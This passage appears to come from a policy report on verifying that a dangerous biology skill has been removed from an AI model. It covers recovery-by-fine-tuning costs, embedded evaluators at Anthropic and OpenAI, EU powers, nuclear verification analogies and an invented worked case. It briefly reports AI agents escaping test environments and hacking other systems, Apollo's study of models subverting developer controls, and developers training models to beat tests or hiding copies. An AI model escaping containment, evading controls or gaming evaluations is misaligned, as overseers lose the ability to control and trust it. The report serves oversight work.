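A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second would need about 42 hours, and 64 such chips could finish in about 40 minutes. The unexplained 5% at the monitored site would be enough for more than 25,000 such runs. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so fine-tuning them needs even less computation. The estimate also assumes a generous amount of data, since Che and colleagues restored much of a smaller model's biology knowledge with 128 examples.

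Even with better meters, the owner could copy the model and fine-tune it on rented chips elsewhere. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to leave smaller users alone. They warn that monitoring can expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Watching every cluster of 64 chips would mean watching universities, hospitals and thousands of companies, and would still miss someone who trained more slowly on fewer chips.

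Some skills can return without any training, since even the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could use dangerous text in a prompt. A developer might therefore remove the knowledge and later connect the model to a search engine or a library of scientific papers. The weights and their hash would stay the same, and the extra computing would look like ordinary use. The model might also pass difficult questions to an older model that still had the knowledge.

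Documents restore some parts of a removed capability better than others. A model can look up a temperature or an ingredient, but it may not find written instructions for diagnosing why an experiment failed. It also needs enough general ability to understand what it reads, so the risk that documents will restore the capability probably grows as models improve. A verifier should therefore register the tools and document collections connected to a model, and retest the whole system when they change. A verifier can't do this for an open-weight model, because each user decides what to connect.

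### Stating a claim as time and cost

If rebuilding can't be ruled out, a developer can at least estimate how hard it would be. The CWC already uses time as a standard in one case, when a state temporarily converts a weapons plant to destroy its stockpile. The annex, reproduced in the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, requires that restarting weapons production there take at least as long as at a plant that is closed and under maintenance. At a closed plant, the state must disconnect production equipment, seal pipes, and block roads and railways used for heavy transport.

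The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran relied on a similar idea. American officials estimated that Iran could make enough enriched uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and that the agreement's limits would extend this to about a year. They chose a year to give other governments time to notice and respond.

For an AI model, the estimate has to cover every route that the verifier has not ruled out. The figures below are invented.

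| Route back to the skill | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an undeclared backup | 15 minutes | Almost nothing |
| Fine-tune the treated model | 4 months | $400,000 |
| Fine-tune a comparable public model | 5 months | $450,000 |
| Train a new model from scratch | 1 year | $300 million |

If the verifier can't account for the backups, the developer could have the skill back in 15 minutes, however well it treated the declared model. If the verifier is satisfied that no backups remain, that time rises to four months. Starting from the treated model instead of a public one then saves the developer one month and $50,000, which is a useful measure of how much of the skill the treatment left behind.

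Collecting data and finding experts would take most of the four months. At $3 per chip-hour, the 42 chip-hours of fine-tuning cost about $126, while the WMDP questions and texts cost $200,000 or more. An estimate that counts only computing costs would therefore be far too low for someone who starts with nothing, but about right for a developer that kept its dangerous dataset.

A rebuilding figure consequently needs to name who is doing the rebuilding and what they start with. It also has to define success, since restoring a multiple-choice score may take an afternoon while restoring useful help with a laboratory project takes months. The evidence should come from recovery curves that compare the treated model with a clean baseline, and from teams that really tried. If 20 independent teams each spend $400,000 and all fail, the verifier can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of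 such teams would succeed:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

With several hundred capable groups in the world, that would still allow for dozens of successes.

Finally, the estimate of how long rebuilding would take needs an expiry date, because public models improve, chips get cheaper, and other people may publish the missing data. A claim that rebuilding takes four months could become false without the developer doing anything, so the verifier should repeat the estimate at fixed intervals and whenever someone releases a much stronger public model.

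## Giving inspectors access without giving away the model

A verifier has to retrain the model to run a recovery test, and read the developer's storage records to look for old copies. Developers have good reasons to resist both. A thief who obtained the weights would have an expensive product and, if the removal had failed, the dangerous capability too. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar conflict for decades, because a state won't let foreigners study the design of its warheads just to prove that they are real.

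### What each test requires

| What the verifier wants to do | The least access that would be enough |
|---|---|
| Ask benchmark questions and try jailbreaks | Questions and answers, with the developer's filters switched off |
| Run a recovery test | Fine-tuning with the verifier's own examples and settings |
| Examine activations, or search for text that unlocks answers | The weights, or a machine that runs the verifier's code on them |
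| Check how the developer trained or treated the model | Training data, code, logs and checkpoints |
| Look for copies, passwords or a second model | Storage and network records, and private interviews with staff |

Developers reveal the least about a model when they only let inspectors prompt it, but this access supports the weakest conclusions, because fine-tuning can restore a capability that no prompt brings out.

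The developer can fine-tune the model on its own machines, using examples that the verifier supplies, so it doesn't have to hand over the weights. The verifier should check that the training took place, for instance by including an invented fact in the examples and asking the model about it afterwards.

Inspectors also need access to more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A developer that has removed a skill from its public model may still be using the unmodified version internally.

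### Who does the checking

| Verifier | What it can see | What it can publish | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything it has recorded | Whatever it chooses | Cooperation from its own staff |
| A hired or embedded third party | What its contract allows | Its conclusions, after any redactions | Nothing |
| A state regulator | What the law covers | Findings, usually without trade secrets | Documents and access, with fines for refusal |
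| An international inspectorate | What the treaty covers | Reports to member states | What members have accepted, if they enforce it |

The developer knows the most and has the most at stake in the answer. Even an honest developer makes mistakes that an outsider can catch. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". It judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because tests and experience since the model's release supported it.

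A third party can correct such errors only if the developer gives it access. A regulator can insist on access but may lack the expertise to know what to ask for. No international inspectorate for AI exists yet.

### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

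Two METR reviews give some idea of how much private evidence matters. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report, because METR agreed to the review before the new access began. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models' abilities were limited. But examples Anthropic had left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

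The other case concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report said the effect was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was true on that figure, but readers would have learned much more from the number itself. After seeing the private data, METR agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

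A removal claim could mislead in the same way. A developer could truthfully report that a treated model stayed below the danger threshold in a recovery test, but not mention that it scored within a point of the threshold.

METR's fuller assessment, published the same day, had the opposite problem. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

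A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full report. Anthropic refused, though its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied on 4 December that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument is strong because the OPCW has handled chemical companies' secrets in confidence for decades.

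### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a separate task: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory; and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can sample the checkpoints and training records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms and Apollo's rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not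 ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. Transluce staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review some of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff, pays for computing but not for their work, and decides on requests for further access. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI declined, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its unredacted findings still go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

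That last restriction would be a serious problem when checking that a capability had been removed. If the assessors found that an internal model still had the skill, they could tell the committee but not the public. The interview rules would be another serious problem. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who knew about a hidden copy would probably want to talk without the company's knowledge.

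Critics told NPR that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. They noted none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

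Independence is also hard to guarantee by contract. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Assessors may also have to wait before publishing, because OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems first (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense after a failed removal, because the details could show attackers how to restore the skill.

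### What governments can demand

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more leading models than most governments have, but it relies on developers' consent. The government told Parliament on 3 December that the institute continues to test the most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model three months earlier.

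The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026, under the EU's AI Act. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access, or gives incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

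A penalty for incomplete information would be useful against a developer that left a model off its inventory. But Article 92 covers access to the model and doesn't mention searching offices or backup drives. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover an untreated model it never released. Investigations by the Commission may soon test that exemption. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

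Members of the US Congress have put forward three major AI proposals, none of which was law in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

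None of these arrangements, as published or reported, requires a developer to prove that it has removed a capability. The embedded assessors mostly study whether models misbehave and whether anyone would notice. The Commission comes closest, because it could order a developer to reduce a risk and would then have to decide whether the developer had done so. The Act doesn't specify a recovery test, a clean baseline or a search for copies, so the Commission would have to choose its own standard of proof.

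### How nuclear inspectors examine a secret object

If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, an inspector needs to know that the object in a container is a warhead and not a dummy. But the radiation from a real warhead reveals details of its design.

One answer is an information barrier. A detector measures the object inside a closed box, a simple computer compares the result with agreed limits, and the box shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002. The systems checked, among other things, whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum.

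Both sides have to trust the box. The owner fears that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector fears that it has a hidden switch that turns the light green. They can build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart. Even a box that works as intended would pass a dummy that contained enough weapons-grade plutonium.

A template makes the comparison stricter. The two sides record the radiation pattern of one warhead that both accept as genuine, store it under joint seal, and compare later objects with it. This can detect much more convincing dummies, but the template is a secret that someone could steal.

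In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two objects without recording the secret pattern. Their paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, adapts an idea from cryptography, in which a person proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In simplified form, the method works as follows.

1. The two sides choose a reference warhead. The inspector might pick one at random from a deployed missile, because a state is unlikely to rely on dummies for its own defence.
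2. The owner secretly prepares two sets of detectors that permanently count the neutrons hitting them. It gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead should bring the total to the same number everywhere.
3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test.
4. A machine fires neutrons through both objects. Dense parts block more neutrons, so fewer reach the detectors behind them.
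5. The inspector reads only the totals.

The invented figures below use a total of 1,000.

| Detector position | Secret starting count | Neutrons through a real warhead | Total | Neutrons through a dummy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Outer shell | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,150 |
| Centre | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 |

With a real warhead, the inspector sees about 1,000 on every detector, the same as if the detectors had started at zero with no object present. Each total varies by chance by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The starting counts vary by chance too, so the inspector learns nothing about the design even from the noise. The dummy's excess of 150 is almost five times the usual variation and would be hard to attribute to chance.

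The owner could try to hide the dummy by preparing one set of detectors to match it. But the inspector might put that set behind the reference warhead, and the totals would then be wrong. The owner has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in each round, and a one-in-32 chance over five independent rounds. A cheating owner also risks exposing its secrets, because wrong totals reveal something about the objects. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues built a working version and used it to distinguish arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, though not real warheads.

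### What carries over to a sealed computer

A sealed computing environment is the equivalent of the closed box for an AI model. Both sides inspect a group of machines and cut them off from outside networks. The developer loads the weights, the verifier loads its tests, and only agreed results leave. The seal also protects the verifier's secrets, since a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model to pass the tests.

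Some parts of verification are easier for models than for warheads. A hash shows whether two files are identical, without any measurement noise. The verifier can try the procedure beforehand on a public model in which someone has hidden a skill, and if the test fails to find it, the test doesn't work. The verifier can also protect the weights by limiting how much data each test releases. If each test releases one kilobyte of results, a thousand tests release one megabyte, which is a millionth of the size of a one-terabyte model.

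This limit protects the weights much better than it protects ideas. A valuable training technique may fit in a paragraph, so someone still has to read what leaves the room.

Comparison with a reference object works poorly for verifying removal. The 2014 protocol shows that two objects match, whereas a removal claim is about something missing. The natural reference would be a version of the model that never had the capability, but no leading model has such a counterpart. Even if one existed, its weights would differ from those of a model whose capability had really been removed, so the verifier would have to compare how quickly the two models learn the skill.

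A good recovery test also can't follow a fixed plan, as a neutron test can, because testers look at the first results, notice a wrong setting or a badly formatted answer, and try again. If they saw only a red or green light, they couldn't tell a successful removal from a software fault. It is probably better to let a few cleared people see everything inside the room and to check what they take out. These inspectors would be more like embedded assessors than users of a zero-knowledge protocol.

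Cryptographic proofs could still help with narrow questions, such as whether the inspected weights got a stated score on a stated test. But Daley notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that such a protocol can't determine how much remaining risk a government should accept. Inspectors working in a sealed room also can't detect a copy that was never brought into it.

### A challenge right for AI

Embedded assessors and sealed rooms are ways to inspect models that the developer has declared. To look for undeclared ones, inspectors would need something like the CWC's right to demand a short-notice search of any site. The CWC allows only a member state to make that demand, and none ever has.

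Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and propose that a new international organisation continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. An anomaly in computing activity would automatically give inspectors the right to visit, so no government would have to accuse another. They argue that states don't request challenge inspections when a powerful ally protects the violator. This only partly explains why states didn't request one in Syria, but an automatic trigger would also help with the other reasons, because no state would have to risk retaliation or reveal its sources by making an accusation.

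Automatic triggers produce false alarms. If monitors checked 200 data centres every week and wrongly reported an anomaly in 1% of the checks, there would be about 104 false alarms a year. Inspectors couldn't treat each one as an emergency, so they should probably request records first and visit only if the records don't explain the alarm.

Computing activity is also the wrong trigger for many removal cases, because fine-tuning a skill back into a model takes too little computing to stand out. Better triggers would include an unexplained transfer the size of the model, a customer receiving answers that the treated model shouldn't be able to give, or a server running weights whose hash isn't on the register. An international body could also let its own inspectors request a search, as the IAEA does, and accept reports from employees.

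The CWC's timetable would be far too slow. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after landing to enter a site, while a one-terabyte model can be sent over a 10-gigabit link in about 13 minutes. Getting inspectors there faster wouldn't solve this, so network and storage logs that the developer can't alter must already exist when the alarm is raised. An alarm should oblige the developer to stop deleting records at once. Limiting the outgoing connection to 10 megabits per second would help as well, since less than half the model could leave in 108 hours.

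A developer could also respond to an alarm by deleting the undeclared copy. That would conceal a violation, but it would also destroy that copy, whereas shells trucked to another depot still exist. Inspectors should therefore be mainly concerned with whether the model left the site before the deletion.

States may not accept such a right. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, giving extra weight to deep access and automatic triggers. START I, a treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The weights are a matter of judgement, but the gap is large, even though biological weapons are also a serious danger. Wan and colleagues attribute the strongest agreements to political balance, since both superpowers had the incentive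 and the means to demand inspections. They expect oversight of leading AI models to remain selective and less intrusive.

### Secrets, security and skills

Developers object that inspectors will learn trade secrets, and governments will object that inspectors will learn military secrets. Daley argues that better monitoring can make this problem worse. A record of chip use meant to show compliance may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and better analysis extracts more information from the same record. The inspected side then restricts access, uncertainty grows, and critics demand more access. He recommends designing each monitoring channel so that the inspected side can check exactly what it revealed, but concedes that some leakage is unavoidable.

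The objection is weaker for checking a removal claim than for most other checks. Reporting that the treated model needed as many examples as the baseline to relearn a skill reveals almost nothing about how the developer trains its models. Training records reveal much more, so it would be reasonable to let inspectors read those only on the developer's premises.

Giving inspectors access also gives thieves more targets. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and had probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. This is a good argument against sending weights to evaluators, but it applies much less if evaluators work inside the developer's own security. They would still have to protect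 their notes and any dangerous test questions they brought with them.

The shortage of skilled inspectors is harder to solve. Besides the gap in pay, Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment already drives experienced people away. An AI inspectorate could drop that limit and borrow specialists for short periods, but those who expect to return to the industry may hesitate to offend potential employers.

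Even skilled inspectors need a claim they can test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify, and that methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are still immature. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each evaluation around specific claims that assessors try to confirm or refute. Removal suits this approach better than most safety questions because a developer can state which skill it removed, from which file, and how much training it should take to restore that skill. A small group of experts could design the recovery test, and less specialised staff could repeat it. But the more closely these staff follow a fixed procedure, the more easily a developer can prepare for it.

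## A worked case: judging one developer's claim

Tarnbrook is an invented AI developer that offers a model called T-4 through its own servers. An earlier version could help people diagnose why their attempts to grow a dangerous virus had failed. Tarnbrook says that T-4 no longer has this skill and asks a verifier to confirm it. All the figures about Tarnbrook are illustrative.

The case is favourable. Tarnbrook unlearned the skill and then distilled the result into a new model that started from random weights. T-4 has only 20 billion weights, so the company could also afford to train a clean baseline, a similar model that never saw the virology material. The developer of a leading model would probably not have such a baseline.

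### Write the claim

Tarnbrook's first draft says that T-4 "cannot help anyone make a biological weapon". Nobody could test this, because it doesn't say what counts as help or how hard someone has to try. The verifier and the company agree on two narrower claims:

1. Someone who fine-tunes T-4 on up to 10,000 examples gets no more help with failed virus cultures than they would by fine-tuning the clean baseline in the same way. They may also give either model textbooks and search tools.
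2. Tarnbrook has no other model with this skill, apart from those on its inventory.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) similarly divides a claim about hacking into smaller claims that testers can check with harmless stand-in tasks under stated conditions. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which covers protections against misuse, also advises developers to state their assumptions and the attackers they have in mind.

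Proud and Fram write a removal claim as a pair of limits:

loss of useful skills ≤ ε

highest dangerous score, over all permitted attacks and question formats ≤ τ

The second limit applies to the most successful attack, so a developer can't pass by averaging it with weak ones. Tarnbrook's verifier keeps this rule but replaces the fixed limit τ with a comparison:

gap = T-4's score after an attack − clean baseline's score after the same attack

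*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction for classifiers.

### Fix the pass and fail criteria

Nuclear inspectors had to quantify similar choices. In 1977, an advisory group gave the IAEA estimates of how much material is significant, how soon inspectors should notice a loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes these estimates as provisional guidelines for planning, not requirements.

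Tarnbrook's verifier decides that a gap of more than ten percentage points would matter. The margin of error is four points, so T-4 passes if the largest measured gap is six points or less and fails if it is more than 14. If the gap is in between, the verifier does more testing. Proud and Fram allowed for error in the same way. They wanted to remove half of a model's ability to write Perl programs, but required a measured loss of 56%. T-4 must also learn an unrelated harmless skill as fast as the baseline does, because a model that had become bad at learning would otherwise pass.

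The verifier files these criteria with a third party before any testing. *Forgetting by Rewriting* shows how easily experts can be wrong about their own experiments. The researchers wrote down a prediction before each run, and only 70 of the 131 predictions held. A verifier who chose the threshold after seeing the scores could probably find a plausible reason for either verdict.

Tarnbrook also has to freeze T-4 at this point. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) runs its recovery tests only after fixing every setting of its unlearning method. If Tarnbrook kept adjusting T-4 between tests, it would end up training the model to pass them.

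### Take the inventory and check the records

Tarnbrook's inventory lists T-4, the original model, the unlearned teacher, 30 checkpoints and a version made for a drug company. The verifier notices that the drug company's version descends from the original model, so it probably still has the skill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls it "portfolio blindness" when an audit is right about a company's best-known model but misses a riskier one. Tarnbrook withdraws that version and puts it under joint custody, along with the original model, the teacher and the checkpoints. All of these will be destroyed when the checks are finished.

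The verifier then checks the training transcript by re-running the last segments and a random selection of earlier ones. It confirms from the records that T-4 started from random weights and that its hash matches the file on Tarnbrook's servers. If T-4 had started as a copy of the teacher, the verifier would have had to raise its estimate of the chance that the skill survives.

### Run the recovery tests

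As Yoon and colleagues recommend, the test tasks don't reuse any questions or texts from the unlearning. The verifier fine-tunes T-4 and the baseline on the same examples, using some settings that Tarnbrook doesn't know in advance.

Two results from Proud and Fram affect how the verifier runs these tests. Models trained to keep refusing after someone edits out their internal refusal signal still refused at least 89% of the time, but fine-tuning broke their refusals within eight steps. Resistance to an attack the developer expected is therefore weak evidence of resistance to other attacks.

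They also found that rounding can hide the effect of a recovery attack. Developers often train models with 32 bits per weight and release them with 16, which can erase very small changes. In the gentlest attack on the Perl model, 82% of the improvement visible at 32 bits disappeared in the 16-bit version. Rounding hid almost none of the improvement from stronger attacks. The verifier therefore tests T-4 both at full precision and in the form that customers use.

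The largest gap in 60 comparisons is five points. Chance alone would probably produce a gap about that large in that many comparisons, so T-4 passes.

To learn how strongly a pass supports the developer's claim, the verifier has already tried the procedure on 80 small models. It detected the skill in 32 of the 40 models where engineers had hidden it (80%) and wrongly flagged two of the 40 that never had it (5%). Both rates are rough estimates, and a determined developer might hide the skill better than these engineers did.

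### Search for copies

Tarnbrook lists 4,000 storage drives. The auditors pick 1,000 at random and compare every large file with the original model. They estimate an 80% chance that a hidden copy would be on a listed drive at all, since the model takes up only 40 gigabytes and would fit on a phone. The search would therefore catch a single hidden copy about 20% of the time:

0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2

False alarms are not a concern, because a file either matches the original's weights closely or doesn't. The auditors find nothing.

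As with faked shells, a partial search is more likely to find something when several things are hidden. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, calculates that inspecting a random tenth of the 7,852 Starlink satellites would give a 37% chance of detecting a hidden warhead if five satellites carried one. Tarnbrook would need only one copy, so the closer comparison is a single warhead, for which the chance would be about 9%.

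### Do the arithmetic

Before the tests, the verifier estimated a 20% chance that the skill survived in T-4's weights and a 20% chance that an undeclared copy existed.

Imagine 1,000 developers in Tarnbrook's position. The skill survives in 200 of their models, and the recovery test misses 40 of these. It correctly clears 760 of the other 800. So 800 models pass, and 40 of them still have the skill:

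40 / (40 + 760) = 5%

Similarly, 200 of the developers have an undeclared copy, and the audit misses 160 of them. It clears all 800 of the others:

160 / (160 + 800) = 16.7%

If the two problems are independent, the chance that T-4 has neither is

0.95 × 0.833 = 79%

The table shows what better tests would achieve.

| Evidence | Chance the skill survives in the weights | Chance of an undeclared copy | Chance of neither |
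|---|---|---|---|
| As carried out | 5.0% | 16.7% | 79% |
| Recovery test catches 95% of cases | 1.3% | 16.7% | 82% |
| Recovery test catches every case | 0% | 16.7% | 83% |
| Auditors search all 4,000 drives | 5.0% | 4.8% | 90% |

Searching the remaining drives would add about 11 percentage points, while a perfect recovery test would add only about four. Tarnbrook's verifier should therefore spend its next dollar on the search, even though researchers may find the recovery test more interesting to improve.

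*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows that small doubts add up quickly. Part of an argument about hacking risk depended on seven components, and each had to be about 99.3% certain for the whole to reach 95%. Each of Tarnbrook's two claims would have to be about 97.5% certain to reach the same level.

The assumption of independence is questionable, because a developer dishonest enough to keep a copy might also have trained T-4 to beat the test. Barrett and colleagues describe a more cautious method, which subtracts both doubts from 100%. Here it gives 78.3%, and if the 5% and 16.7% are right, the true figure can't be lower, however the two problems are related. But a link between them could also change those two figures. In extreme cases of this sort, IRBA's *ISA 705 Revised* requires a financial auditor to decline to give an opinion if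 several uncertainties could interact so that no overall judgement is possible, even with enough evidence about each one.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimates. If Tarnbrook had used ordinary unlearning without distillation, the verifier might reasonably have started with a 50% chance that the skill survived. The same clean test would then lower that chance to only 17%, and the chance of neither problem would fall to 69%. The verifier should publish its starting estimates next to the result so readers who disagree can substitute their own.

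### Set the monitoring and the expiry date

Tarnbrook agrees to register new versions of T-4, keep storage and network logs that it can't alter, and report any retraining or new tools. Under the AI Security Institute's principles, the plan for regular reassessment comes before the final decision. This order makes sense because a developer has less reason to accept monitoring once it has a favourable verdict.

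The verdict will last six months. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that an audit's conclusions lapse or drop to a lower level when the conditions behind them change. For T-4, such changes would include retraining, a new connection to a scientific database, or a credible report from an employee about a hidden copy. Outside events matter too. The AI Security Institute notes that other people's research, such as a new way to draw out a model's abilities, may give users capabilities that earlier tests missed.

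### Issue the verdict

| Verdict on the model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Not shown by default | Low scores on ordinary questions, with the model set up as customers use it |
| Not found by determined users | Low scores after varied prompts, jailbreaks and work by expert teams, with the developer's filters off |
| Costly to regain | Recovery tests that stay below a fixed score up to a stated amount of training |
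| No easier to regain than for a model that never had it | Recovery tests that match a clean baseline, normal learning of harmless skills, and training records that agree |

T-4 earns the strongest verdict. But these verdicts apply to one file, so the verifier makes a separate statement about copies:

"With up to 10,000 training examples, restoring this skill to T-4 is no easier than teaching it to a model that never had it. We found no undeclared copy of the original model, but our search would probably have missed one if one existed. This verdict expires in six months."

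The verifier should not certify that Tarnbrook as a company has lost the skill. A 21% chance of being wrong is too high for a skill that could contribute to an epidemic, and searching the other 3,000 drives would cut that chance to about 10%. Similarly, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the IAEA does not report that a state has no undeclared nuclear facilities if the state has accepted only the basic inspection agreement, which gives inspectors little means of checking.

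Certainty about a whole company would also cost much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for a short audit that relies heavily on the company's word, and several million dollars a year for one designed to catch deliberate deception. It judged that the most demanding level, meant to be strong enough for a treaty, was not feasible as of January 2026.

### If the weights are already public

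If Tarnbrook had published T-4 before the verifier arrived, some of the work would be easier because anyone could repeat the recovery tests and check the file's hash. But the limit of 10,000 examples would no longer be realistic, because attackers could train the model for as long as they liked. Monitoring Tarnbrook would not show what other people did with T-4, and their copies would remain after the verdict expired. "Costly to regain" would therefore be a weak assurance, and the verifier should test with the largest budget a serious attacker could have.

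If Tarnbrook had published the original model instead, the claim would fail at the inventory, whatever the tests of T-4 showed.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why a verifier should test a model on the developer's machines before the weights are published. When Moonshot announced that it had reduced the model's hacking skill, it had not yet published the weights, and Maier pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its figures. Once the weights were public, outsiders could test them, but Moonshot could no longer withdraw them.

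It should also check what other public models can do. Constantin reports that an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 81% for the released Kimi. Even if Moonshot had removed the skill completely, attackers could have used DeepSeek's model.

### If the developer refuses fine-tuning access

Now suppose that Tarnbrook keeps T-4 on its servers and lets the verifier ask questions but not fine-tune the model, citing trade secrets. If questioning catches only 30% of surviving skills, with the same 5% false alarms, a clean result leaves a 15.6% chance that the skill is still there:

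(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.156

The best verdict the verifier can then give is "not found by determined users". The verifier should give no opinion on whether the skill is gone. Likewise, under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an American auditing standard, an auditor should ordinarily decline to give an opinion when the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and recommends that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company. Suppose that 60% of developers whose models still have the skill would refuse, compared with 30% of developers whose models don't. The refusal alone would raise the chance that T-4 has the skill from 20% to 33%, and clean answers to the questions would then lower it only to 27%.

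Before drawing that conclusion, the verifier should offer to let Tarnbrook run the fine-tuning itself, which would protect the weights. If Tarnbrook still refused, its appeal to trade secrets would be much less convincing. The developer might, however, be hiding something other than the skill, as Iraq often was.
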